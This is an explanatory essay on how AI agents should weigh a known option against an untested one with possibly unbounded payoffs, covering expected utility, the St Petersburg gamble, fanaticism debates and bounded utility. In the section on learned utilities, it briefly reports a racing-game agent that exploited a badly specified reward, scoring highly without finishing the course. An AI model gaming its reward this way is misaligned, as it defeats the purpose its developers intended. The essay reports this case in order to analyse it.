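# How AI agents should choose between known and untested options when payoffs are unbounded

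## The choice between a known option and an untested one

Decision theory studies how a person, firm or computer program should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. One recurring problem is how to choose between an option of known value and one that nobody has tried. A doctor may have a drug with a long record and a new compound that might work far better, and a software agent may have a routine it has checked and another it has just written. The problem is mild when the new option can be only somewhat better, but severe when there is no limit to how much better it could be. The standard method weights each payoff by its probability, so a tiny chance of an enormous payoff can outweigh any known benefit. Mathematicians encountered this difficulty in the eighteenth century when they studied games of chance. It has returned with AI systems that choose actions using value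 estimates learned from data, because those estimates can be both very large and wrong.

Suppose an agent has two options. The *known option* yields 10, and the agent has verified this. The *untested option* yields 1,000,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0, but these figures are only the agent's own estimate or someone else's claim. Before choosing, the agent can run a test that reveals what the untested option would yield. *Verification*, or testing, means getting evidence about an option's payoff before relying on it. It usually takes resources, so it isn't always worth doing.

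### Expected utility

The usual tool for comparing the two options is expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, where the weight of each outcome is the probability that the act leads to it:

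EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

| Option | Possible payoffs | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 10 for certain | 1 × 10 = 10 |
| Untested | 1,000,000 with probability 0.001; 0 with probability 0.999 | 0.001 × 1,000,000 + 0.999 × 0 = 1,000 |

By this measure the untested option is a hundred times better, although an agent that takes it gets nothing 999 times out of 1,000. The two options would tie only if the probability of the large payoff fell to 1 in 100,000.

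The payoffs are amounts of utility, not money, and their sizes matter as well as their order. The encyclopedia's example is a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If carrying it is worth 5, getting wet 0 and walking dry without it 10, then taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same ranking, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. So an agent can rank every outcome correctly and still choose badly if it is wrong about how much better one outcome is than another. In the running example, if the large payoff were really worth 5,000, it would still be by far the best outcome, but the untested option's expected utility would drop to 5.

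### Unbounded utility, the St Petersburg gamble and heavy tails

A utility function is *bounded* if its values stay between a fixed lower limit and a fixed upper limit. It is *unbounded*, in the sense that matters for this problem, if for any outcome and any factor, some other outcome is better by that factor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) distinguishes unbounded utility from infinite utility. An unbounded function can give every outcome a finite value, whereas Pascal's wager rests on a single outcome, eternal life, of infinite value.

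*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises an argument the economist Robert Aumann made against unbounded utility. If utilities were unbounded, then for any probability above zero there would be some prize so good that the agent would give up a long and happy life for that probability of the prize, with a worse outcome otherwise. The same reasoning applies to the running example. If the chance of the large payoff falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion, but the payoff rises to 100 billion, the untested option has an expected utility of 100, still ten times that of the known one. Philosophers call an agent *reckless* if it accepts such trades at any probability above zero. With a bounded utility function, a larger payoff can't always make up for a lower probability. If no outcome can be worth more than 5,000, a 0.001 chance of the best outcome adds at most 5 to an option's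 expected utility.

The oldest and cleanest case of unbounded payoffs is the *St Petersburg gamble*. Someone flips a fair coin until it first comes up heads, and the player wins 2 if that happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on, so that heads on flip n pays 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ. Each possible prize therefore contributes the same amount to the expectation:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

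*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) illustrates the growth with shortened versions of the game, which pay nothing if heads has not appeared within n flips. The n-flip version has an expected payoff of exactly n, so a ten-flip game matches the known option's 10, an eleven-flip game beats it, and a thousand-flip game matches the untested option. The full game is at least as good as every shortened version whatever the coin does, and sometimes better, so it must be worth more than any finite amount. Yet every prize is finite, and the player wins 4 or less three times in four and more than 10 only one time in eight. Russell and Isaacs conclude that the gamble has no fair price, because any sure payment is either too low or, if something could be better than every finite sum, too high.

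Nicolaus Bernoulli raised an early form of the St. Petersburg paradox in a letter of 1713. His cousin Daniel answered it in 1738 by supposing that each additional coin is worth less to a richer person, which makes the value of the game finite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, modern decision theorists find this reply too narrow, because one can raise the prizes until the nth is worth 2ⁿ in utility, and the sum again grows by 1 with every term. The problem arises even if the casino almost certainly lacks unlimited funds, because any probability above zero that the offer is genuine makes the expected utility infinite. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that, for agents whose beliefs follow an algorithmic probability distribution, expected utilities under a computable utility function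 converge only if that function is bounded.

The sum does not converge because large prizes become rare too slowly. Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a study of errors in learned rewards, formally defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if e^(tx) × F̄(x) grows without limit for every t greater than 0, where F̄(x) is the probability of a value above x. For example, suppose the chance of a payoff above 100 is 1 in 1,000. With an exponential tail, the chance of a payoff above 200 is 1 in 1,000,000. If doubling the payoff only halves the chance, as with the St Petersburg prizes, it is about 1 in 2,000.

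A heavy tail does not by itself make an expectation infinite, since many heavy-tailed distributions have a finite mean. The running example has only two payoffs, and strictly speaking, a finite set of payoffs cannot have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues treat a quantity as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. The payoff of 1,000,000 represents the upper end of such a range.

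### What can be wrong with an untested option

Suppose the agent takes the untested option and gets something worth less than 10. There are three quite different explanations.

The simplest explanation for a bad outcome is chance. The agent had its figures right, but the draw went against it, as it does 999 times in 1,000. Machine learning researchers call this kind of uncertainty *aleatoric*, as opposed to *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is an introduction to the distinction. The common view, according to the review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025), is that more information can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

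Alternatively, the agent's model of the world was mistaken. It believed that the large payoff had a probability of 0.001 when the true figure was, say, one in a million. The expected payoff was then only 1, and the agent had calculated correctly from a wrong probability. An agent can be ignorant in this way even when nothing is random. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) describe an agent that must choose between a sure 0.6 and the value of a binary digit very far along in π. The digit is a fixed 0 or 1, but the agent probably cannot compute it, and if it cannot predict such digits better than a coin flip, it does best to take the 0.6.

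The remaining explanation is that the agent correctly predicted what would happen but misjudged what the outcome was worth. This can happen when the agent relies on a *learned utility*, or score, which is an estimate of value produced by a model trained on data. A common example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model on people's judgements and then train a language model to earn high rewards from it. Kwa and colleagues point out that such a reward always contains some error, because the data are limited or the human judges are biased. They write the learned reward U as the sum of the true utility V and an error X. If an outcome has a score of 1,000,000 and a true value of 5, the error is 999,995, and the known option was better. They also cite a 2016 case in which an agent trained on a badly specified reward in a racing video game scored highly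 without completing the course.

Philosophers make similar distinctions. *Types of uncertainty* distinguishes ordinary uncertainty about the state of the world, uncertainty about what an act would lead to in each state, and what it calls ethical uncertainty, where the agent cannot assign precise utilities to outcomes. An agent that relies on a learned utility is in one respect worse off than an agent with ethical uncertainty, because the learned utility can be precise but wrong.

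What a test can do depends on which of these problems the agent faces. If the untested option's payoff is already fixed but unknown, a test can reveal it. The running example is meant to be this kind of case. If the payoff depends on a coin that has yet to fall, inspecting the coin can improve the agent's probabilities but cannot reveal the result. If the learned utility is wrong, the test has to measure true value in some other way, because running the same scoring model again will return the same score. It also matters whether the agent can test an option without committing to it. In the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues, which covers long series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, an agent tests a hypothesis by choosing the option it recommends and seeing what reward follows. A failed test there loses at most one round's reward. The running example is easier because the agent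 gets the test result before it chooses.

### Options without end

Many AI agents, unlike the agents in textbook decision problems, have no list of options to choose from. *ARIA* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tasks with a predefined set of actions, each of which a program can check for validity, from open-ended tasks such as negotiation, where an action is any utterance the agent can compose. With a vocabulary of size V and utterances of length L, there are Vᴸ possible actions. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and utterances of only 20 tokens, that is about 10⁹⁴.

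A number like that is still finite, whereas *open-ended* actions have no complete list. The agent can always construct another option, for example by adding a step to a plan or writing another program, so it can compare only a sample. In one set of experiments in *CB-Agent* (2026), the system generates 20 separate replies to the same prompt with its language model, treats them as candidate actions, carries out one, and draws a new sample for the next decision. It cannot choose an excellent action that is not among the 20. People have the same limitation. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a shopper who forgets to buy soap. Buying it was possible and, by the shopper's own standards, better, but it never came to mind.

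Some agents add to their options as they work. In *LAGO*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a coordinating language model splits a task into parts and assigns each to a specialist agent, which it either takes from a library or creates on the spot. A new specialist enters the library only if its result passes a check and it differs enough from those already there. In one series of 50 tasks, the system created 24 specialists and reused existing ones 89 times, so it mostly relied on what had already worked. The check covers only one result on one task, so it doesn't establish how well the specialist will do on the next.

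The choice is harder when the set of options is open-ended, because the agent can verify only some of them. A known option therefore always has untested rivals, including some that nobody has thought of yet. If utility is also unbounded, there may be no best option. Russell and Isaacs discuss an observation by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne that when infinitely many strategies are available, each can be worse than some other. In that case, an agent is not at fault merely because a better option was available.

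### Five answers

Five policies for such choices have serious defenders, and they lead to different choices even in the simple example. An agent that maximises expected utility without a bound takes the untested option if it has to choose without a test, because the expected payoff of 1,000 is more than 10. An agent with a bounded utility function keeps the known option if its ceiling makes the large payoff worth less than 10,000, and otherwise takes the untested one. An agent that ignores very small probabilities keeps the known option if it counts 0.001 as very small. An agent that tests first pays for the test and switches to the untested option only if the result is 1,000,000. An agent that keeps to the known option under uncertainty judges the untested option by the worst payoff it still considers plausible, which is 0, so it takes the 10.

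## The case for maximising expected utility without a bound, and where it fails

An agent that maximises expected utility without a bound will give up a guaranteed payoff of 10 for a one-in-a-trillion chance of 100 trillion. Most people find that absurd. The best argument for the rule is that an agent can avoid this gamble only by refusing one of a series of trades, each of which hardly anyone would refuse.

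### Fifty thousand trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for 10 years but works only with probability 0.999. If the person agrees, the devil offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by 10 and lowers its probability by 0.1%.

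| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 9.99 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 | about 99.8 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 0.37 | about 4 × 10⁹⁹⁹ |
| 6,900 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁰ | about 0.001 | about 10⁶⁸⁹⁷ |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ | about 10⁴⁹⁹⁷⁸ |

No single trade looks bad, because ten times as much life seems worth losing a thousandth of one's remaining chance. Yet someone who accepts all 50,000 trades has given up a certain year for a tiny chance of a far longer life, and will almost certainly get nothing. An agent that maximises expected years accepts them all, because each trade multiplies the expectation by 9.99. After about 6,900 trades, with more than 43,000 still to go, its chance of getting anything has fallen to 0.001, the same as for the untested option in the running example.

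Beckstead and Thomas turn the story into a trilemma by showing that any theory that ranks gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A theory is *reckless* if, for any finite payoff x and any positive probability p, there is some finite payoff y such that a chance p of y is better than x for certain. It is *timid* if, however small a drop in probability must be to count as slight, there is some payoff and some slight drop such that no increase in the payoff makes up for the drop. It is *non-transitive* if A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

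Suppose a theory is not timid. Then there is some size of drop in probability, say 0.1%, that a large enough payoff always outweighs. A 0.999 chance of some larger payoff is therefore better than x for certain, and the same trade can be repeated from there. About 27,600 such drops bring the probability down to one in a trillion, and each step is an improvement. If the theory is transitive, some vast payoff at one in a trillion is then better than x for certain. The same steps lead to any other positive probability, which makes the theory reckless. The acceptable drops cannot shrink so that the chain approaches some threshold without ever passing it, because the definition of timidity counts a drop from just above the threshold to the threshold as slight, and also a drop from there to just below it.

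This derivation does not use expected utility. An agent that maximises expected value is reckless exactly when its values are unbounded, because a payoff worth more than 1/p times as much as x outweighs x even at probability p. Caution about risk doesn't necessarily prevent recklessness. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, an agent transforms the probabilities, so that a chance p of y is worth r(p) × u(y). However small r(p) is, a large enough u(y) outweighs it, so the theory is still reckless unless u has an upper limit.

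Beckstead and Thomas do not recommend any of the three. They mostly set non-transitivity aside, and they argue that timidity has serious drawbacks of its own, such as extreme risk aversion. But the trilemma puts the burden of proof on anyone who rejects the last ticket, who must either say which trade was a mistake or deny that a series of improvements is an improvement overall.

### Wilkinson's defence and Russell's doubts

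Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020) accepts recklessness, which it calls fanaticism. In its example, a donor with $2,000 chooses between two charities. One will certainly use the money to prevent a death from malaria. The other does speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that should be common in the far future. The donation has a tiny chance of making this research succeed and so bringing infinitely many blissful lives into existence. Even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, expected value favours the research. A large enough finite number of lives gives the same result.

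Wilkinson suspects that the most persuasive objection is that this seems absurd. He replies that people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance, and many respondents thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. If people treat 1% as nothing, their sense that a 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance is worth nothing isn't strong evidence. But the feeling that each of the later trades with the devil is a good deal may also be unreliable, because those trades involve lifespans that nobody can imagine.

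Wilkinson's positive arguments use weaker premises than expected value theory. In the one he considers strongest, an agent rejects recklessness and does not think a particular risky option is better than a particular safe one. The agent is also unsure how much good and bad there was in the ancient Indus Valley, which archaeologists know little about and its choice cannot affect. If this uncertainty is spread in a suitable way, the world as a whole is at least as likely to reach any given level of value with the risky option as with the safe one, and more likely to reach some levels. The risky option then *stochastically dominates* the safe one, and nearly every theory ranks it higher, so the agent has to prefer it. Yet the agent would stop preferring it if archaeologists discovered what had happened in the valley, whatever they found. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than recklessness.

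Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that Wilkinson's argument against timid agents relies on a principle that reckless agents also violate. Russell calls it Negative Reflection: if A is not better than B given any possible answer to some question, then A is not better than B. Take two independent gambles of the St Petersburg kind, one with slightly larger prizes. The richer gamble stochastically dominates the other, so it is better. But suppose a reckless agent learns what the richer gamble paid. That prize is finite, however large, and the agent ranks the other gamble, still unplayed, above any finite prize. So the agent judges the richer gamble better overall but not better given any of its results, which violates Negative Reflection. Russell sees much in favour of such principles, partly because of an argument about the value of information that he first gave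 with Isaacs.

The other argument Russell examines comes from Beckstead and Thomas and relies on *Separability*, the principle that which local option is better does not depend on events in a distant galaxy that nobody can affect. Separability leads to recklessness when combined with the modest assumption that a much higher chance of many more happy lives is better. Russell shows that it also leads to a contradiction. Let W be a St Petersburg gamble in happy lives. Let X and Y each give one life fewer than W at the same probabilities: 1 with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8 and so on. W is clearly better than either. An extra coin flip, which has no effect on W, then determines which outcomes of X occur with which outcomes of Y.

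| | Extra coin heads; W's coin first lands heads on flip 1, 2, 3 | Extra coin tails; W's coin first lands heads on flip 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 4, 8 |
| X | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 7, 15 |
| Y | 3, 7, 15 | 1, 1, 1 |
| X + Y | 4, 8, 16 | 4, 8, 16 |
| W + W | 4, 8, 16 | 4, 8, 16 |

If Separability holds, then having W both here and in the distant galaxy is better than having X here and Y there. But the two combinations produce the same number of lives however the coins land. So either Separability is false or something matters besides the number of lives.

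A version of Separability restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes is consistent and still supports recklessness. Russell doubts there is any reason to accept the restricted principle that isn't also a reason to accept the general one. He doesn't claim to know whether recklessness is right, and he thinks every consistent view is strange. Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends the premises of a related argument about ancient Egypt against Russell's objections. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting recklessness completely conflicts with three plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome can be made better or worse. He adds that a positive case for even a weak form of recklessness needs more contentious premises. None of these arguments undermines the trilemma. Russell grants that an agent with transitive rankings must be timid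 or reckless, so the trades with the devil remain the strongest part of the case.

Another defence is that a utility function is supposed to record how much an agent cares about each outcome. On this view, if someone wants more life without limit, a theorist should not tell them to want less just because a sum fails to converge. *Utility need not be bounded*, an online essay, compares this to calculus, where mathematicians accept that some functions have no integral without concluding that the real numbers must have an upper limit.

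This defence has two weaknesses. In the standard theory, a utility function summarises an agent's preferences among gambles. A person can sincerely claim to have unbounded utility, but if no consistent preferences among gambles fit that claim, the person has no such utility function. And a designer who writes an artificial agent's utility function, or trains a model to supply one, can choose a different one.

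### Policies with no expected utility

The devil's tickets all have finite expected values, however large. An agent that takes every possible explanation of its observations seriously faces a worse problem, because it may be unable to assign any of its options a finite value. The 2007 theorem on algorithmic probability, described earlier, suggested this problem. De Blanc (2018), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proves a similar result for an agent that repeatedly acts on an environment and perceives what happens. A policy says what the agent will do after each possible history. Its expected utility is the sum, over possible environments, of each environment's probability multiplied by the utility of what the agent would go on to perceive there. The theorem rests on four assumptions.

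| Assumption | What it means | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded utility | The agent can reach utilities above any number one names | With a bounded function, the expected utility is always finite |
| Computable utility | A program can confirm that a given string of perceptions guarantees at least a certain utility | Some uncomputable functions are unbounded but have finite expectations |
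| Utility determined by perceptions | Only what the agent perceives counts, not what is really there | The proof does not apply, and the answer depends on the function |
| Solomonoff-like prior | Every computable environment has a positive probability, and a program can calculate a lower limit for it | With fewer environments, the sum may converge |

The prior is named after Ray Solomonoff, who proposed giving each hypothesis a weight that depends on the length of the programs that compute it. For example, a prior that gives the i-th program on a list a weight of 2⁻ⁱ meets de Blanc's condition.

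The proof relies on environments whose utility grows faster than their probability shrinks. Because the utility function is computable and unbounded, a program can take any number m and search until it finds a string of perceptions that guarantees a utility of at least m. For each such string, there is an environment that fits everything the agent has seen so far and then supplies the string, whatever the agent does. The proof then uses short programs to describe enormous values of m. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs on a list produces. B(n) exceeds every computable function infinitely often. The prior's lower limits are computable, so one divided by such a limit is too, and B(n) exceeds it infinitely often. Each time it does, there is an environment whose utility multiplied by its probability is at least 1, and infinitely many such terms cannot add up to a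 finite number.

If utility is unbounded only upwards, every policy therefore has an expected utility that is either infinite or undefined. If it is unbounded only downwards, the same reasoning shows that every policy's expected utility is either minus infinity or undefined. If it is unbounded in both directions, both results apply, so every policy's expected utility is undefined.

These environments ignore what the agent does, so they contribute the same terms to every policy. In the running example, the known option is no longer worth 10, because an agent that takes it might also be in one of the environments that later supply vast rewards. Expected utility is either infinite for both options or undefined for both, so the agent cannot rank them. More observations don't help, because an environment that fits the data becomes at least as probable as before.

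De Blanc suspects that the assumption about perceptions is the most questionable, because an agent that fits it is like a person who cares about seeing their family but not about the family. But the assumption does hold for an agent that judges outcomes only by a computable score on its inputs. He suggests that the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function.

### A gamble better than itself

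De Blanc's theorem depends on a particular kind of prior, but other contradictions arise without any prior, as long as the agent has preferences among gambles with infinitely many possible results.

Beckstead and Thomas use recklessness alone to construct a gamble that is better than every payoff it could produce. From any payoff x₀, a reckless agent can find x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain, then x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. Gamble A pays xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ. It is at least as good as the 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ on its own, which is better than xₙ₋₁ for certain, so A is better than each of its possible payoffs. This conflicts with a principle that sounds undeniable, that a gamble is better than another if it is better than every possible result of the other. Since A is better than every possible result of A, the principle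 implies that A is better than itself.

It is possible to reach a contradiction without assuming even that preferences are transitive or that the agent can compare every pair of gambles. Take a baseline outcome X₀ and a series of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on, each more than twice as good as the one before, measured from the baseline. In terms of choices, the agent prefers an even chance of X₂ or X₀ to X₁ for certain, an even chance of X₄ or X₀ to X₂ for certain, and so on. It also prefers an even chance of X₁ or X₀ to X₀ for certain. Values of 0, 1, 3, 9 and 27 would fit. Now consider this gamble:

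X∞ = 1/2 X₀ + 1/4 X₁ + 1/8 X₂ + 1/16 X₄ + …

The argument uses *Dominance*, the principle that if an agent replaces every part of a gamble with something it prefers, it prefers the new gamble, even when the gamble has infinitely many parts. The replacements are below, with illustrative values in brackets.

| Probability | Part of X∞ | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | X₀ (0) | Even chance of X₀ or X₁ (0.5) |
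| 1/4 | X₁ (1) | Even chance of X₀ or X₂ (1.5) |
| 1/8 | X₂ (3) | Even chance of X₀ or X₄ (4.5) |
| 1/16 | X₄ (9) | Even chance of X₀ or X₈ (13.5) |

Every replacement is an improvement, so by Dominance the new gamble is better than X∞. Each replacement gives X₀ half the time, so X₀ has a total probability of 1/2. X₁ comes up in half of the first row, for a probability of 1/4, X₂ in half of the second, for 1/8, and X₄ in half of the third, for 1/16. These are the probabilities of X∞, so the new gamble is the same as X∞, and the agent prefers X∞ to itself.

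The proof adds only probabilities, whose sum converges. It therefore doesn't rely on rearranging a divergent series of utilities, which can produce almost any answer.

If outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, a weaker principle than Dominance is enough to produce a contradiction. For example, a gamble might pay 1, −3, 9, −27, 81 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. If the agent pairs the first payoff with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair contributes a negative amount to the expectation, starting with −1/4. If it instead leaves the first payoff on its own and pairs the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, every group contributes a positive amount, starting with 1/2. The agent must then judge the gamble both worse and better than nothing, unless it denies that a mixture of good gambles is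 good. Anyone who cares without limit about both happiness and suffering faces this problem.

An agent could avoid these contradictions by treating all infinitely good gambles as incomparable, but then it has no reason to want an extra payment added to every possible result, or a higher chance of all the good results. Literally infinite payoffs cause a further problem. For any finite sure thing and any probability p above zero, a reckless agent prefers some larger finite payoff at probability p. An infinite payoff at the same probability is at least as good, so, as Beckstead and Thomas point out, any positive chance of an infinite payoff beats every finite certainty. Such an agent would keep this preference however unlikely the infinite payoff was shown to be, unless it had proof that the payoff was impossible.

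### Three ways to keep unbounded utility

One reply from defenders of unbounded utility is that it is harmless as long as very good and very bad outcomes are unlikely enough. For example, a gamble that pays 2ⁿ with probability 3/4ⁿ, for each positive whole number n, has no largest prize, but its expected payoff is only 3. A utility function is *integrable* under an agent's beliefs if the sum of each outcome's probability times the absolute value of its utility is finite. An agent can restrict itself to gambles with this property. Mixing finitely many of them never produces a St Petersburg gamble, and neither does learning something that had a positive probability. The contradictions above all require mixing infinitely many gambles, which this agent has no obligation to consider.

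I would consider this the best of the replies if it didn't require so much of the agent's beliefs.

The agent must give real St Petersburg gambles a probability of zero, not just a low one. De Blanc's theorem shows that a Solomonoff-like prior fails the condition for every unbounded utility function of the kind he describes, so the agent needs a different prior. *Utility need not be bounded* takes this route by revising the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms, which imply that utility is bounded. The revised axioms admit the St Petersburg game as a second-class case and exclude wilder games, such as one in which every other prize is a loss. A reader objected that some people do give such offers a positive probability and have preferences about them, and that the revised theory only sets their problem aside.

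Another reply gives a reason to think vast payoffs are improbable. An agent told that its choice will decide the fate of N people might penalise the claim in proportion to N, because few people can ever be in such a position. A penalty of 1/N is too weak, because it leaves the agent with the St Petersburg gamble. A penalty of 1/N² makes the sum converge, but it also makes the agent almost impossible to persuade. It would give the untested option's payoff of 1,000,000 a probability of one in a trillion. If a test with a false positive rate of one in a million then reported that the payoff was real, the probability would rise to about one in a million and the expected utility to about 1, so the agent would keep the known option even if the report were true.

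The penalty also addresses only one source of enormous stakes, which is a single agent's influence over a vast number of people. A universe that could contain that many people could also contain them in ordinary situations, all reasoning alike and making the same small choice. None of them would have unusual influence, so the penalty wouldn't apply, but the total at stake would be just as large.

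The simplest reply is that no real agent considers infinitely many outcomes. If every gamble has finitely many outcomes, each with a finite utility, then every expected utility is finite. This rules out the St Petersburg gamble and the construction of X∞.

Limiting each gamble to finitely many outcomes does not remove the recklessness. Each of the devil's tickets has only two possible results, a stated number of happy years or death that night, and the derivation of the trilemma uses only gambles of this kind. An agent that considers two outcomes at a time still accepts all 50,000 trades, and it still prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of 100 trillion to a certain 10. It would be safe only if a single finite list covered the possible outcomes of all its decisions. Such a list would have a best outcome, so the agent's utility function would be bounded.

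Another difficulty with finite lists is that the agent's choice can depend on how long it thinks before it stops listing outcomes. Offered the St Petersburg game, an agent that considers only 9 flips keeps the known option, while one that considers 11 prefers the game. It's also hard to say which list would be complete. Parents' decisions about how to raise a child influence every decision the child will later make, so if the child's decisions have no finite list of results, the parents' decisions don't either.

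### When there is no best option

Even an agent that faces no uncertainty can have trouble with unlimited payoffs. Suppose it may name any whole number and will receive that much utility. Whatever number it names, the next one would have been better, so it cannot follow an instruction to choose the best option.

A bounded utility function does not guarantee a best option either. If the agent can choose any number above 0 and up to 1, and receives that amount unless it chooses exactly 1, which gives it nothing, there is again no best choice. But the agent can choose 0.99 and know that no other choice would give it more than 0.01 extra. In the number game no choice is close to the best in this way, because for any number the agent names, another is a million times larger.

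The problem becomes more serious when the agent chooses in steps. Suppose the devil never runs out of tickets. Accepting one more trade always multiplies the expected payoff by 9.99, so an agent that maximises expected years accepts every time and never hands a ticket to the reaper. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes infinite series of choices like this one, in which each choice seems rational but the series leads to a result far worse than one would expect from the values along the way. Its main example is Satan's apple, from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003). Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many she must leave the Garden. Whatever she does about the other pieces, eating one more is better, because one piece never turns a finite number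 into an infinite one. But if she applies this reasoning to every piece, she eats them all and loses the Garden.

Critics have used similar cases against unbounded utility. *Trust in Bayes* discusses an argument by the philosopher Vann McGee that anyone with an unbounded utility function is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that such arguments have no force when infinitely many decisions are involved. An agent that can bind itself to a whole plan avoids the loss, and they hold that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to loss only for agents that cannot bind themselves. They take this as evidence that unbounded utility may be reasonable. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and should be rejected.

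Even if the excuse is good, committing to a plan prevents the worst result but doesn't identify a best plan. Eve can commit to taking a million pieces and stay in the Garden, and the dying person can commit to stopping after 100 trades. But a plan to stop after 101 trades has a higher expected value, and a plan to stop after 102 has a higher one still.

"Maximise" needs another meaning when there is no best option. The most practical one is to choose the best of the candidates at hand, as an agent does when it generates 20 replies and selects one. This is well defined, but the choice depends on which candidates the agent generates, and a larger sample is likely to contain more extreme ones. Economists usually get a definite answer by adding costs. If each extra unit brings less benefit and costs more than the last, the agent eventually does best by stopping. With the devil's tickets, this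 works only if the cost of a trade also grows roughly tenfold each time, because any fixed fee soon becomes trivial compared with the gain.

Physical limits mean that a best option exists in principle. If an agent playing the number game must produce its answer with a program of at most N bits, it has finitely many programs to choose from, and one of those that eventually stop prints the largest number. No general method can find that program, because that would require knowing which programs eventually stop. The agent can instead set a level in advance and take the first option that reaches it. But the amount of risk it takes then depends on the level, and the instruction to maximise expected utility doesn't determine where to set it.

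## The case for a bounded utility function, and its costs

An agent with a bounded utility function can put a finite value on the St Petersburg gamble, and it stops trading with the devil long before the 50,000th ticket. But a bound alone does not make the agent sensible about untested options. Its choices depend heavily on how large a payoff has to be before further increases stop mattering, and the designer has to set that level because the mathematics does not determine it.

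### What a bound repairs

If every utility lies between 0 and 1, so does every weighted average of utilities, including an average over infinitely many outcomes. Every gamble then has an expected utility, and de Blanc's theorem no longer prevents the agent from ranking its policies. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few axioms ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function, but their theorem covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. An online essay, *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes*, explains that an agent that also ranks gambles with infinitely many outcomes this way needs a bound, because without one it could be offered a St Petersburg gamble in utility, which has no finite expected value. The essay also constructs an agent that obeys the axioms but doesn't value infinite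 gambles by their expected utility, so the axioms alone do not require a bound.

A designer can add a bound without changing the order of sure outcomes. The arctan function always rises but stays between −π/2 and π/2, so an agent that replaces each utility with its arctan still prefers 11 to 10. But its preferences among gambles change. The arctan of 10 is about 1.471 and the arctan of 1,000,000 is about 1.571, so this agent would keep a sure 10 unless the chance of getting 1,000,000 was above roughly 94%.

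A function with an adjustable scale is easier to work with. For payoffs of 0 or more, let

u(x) = x / (x + c)

Utility starts at 0, is one half when the payoff x equals the scale c, and approaches 1 as x grows, without ever reaching it. It is almost proportional to the payoff when x is far below c and hardly changes when x is far above c.

Suppose the dying person's utility in years of life has this form with c = 100. The person accepts five trades and then holds a ticket for 100,000 years that works with probability 0.995. The sixth trade would lower that probability by another 0.1%. Since 100,000 years already has a utility slightly above 0.999, the person refuses, and would refuse however many years the devil offered. With c = 100,000, the person stops after eight trades.

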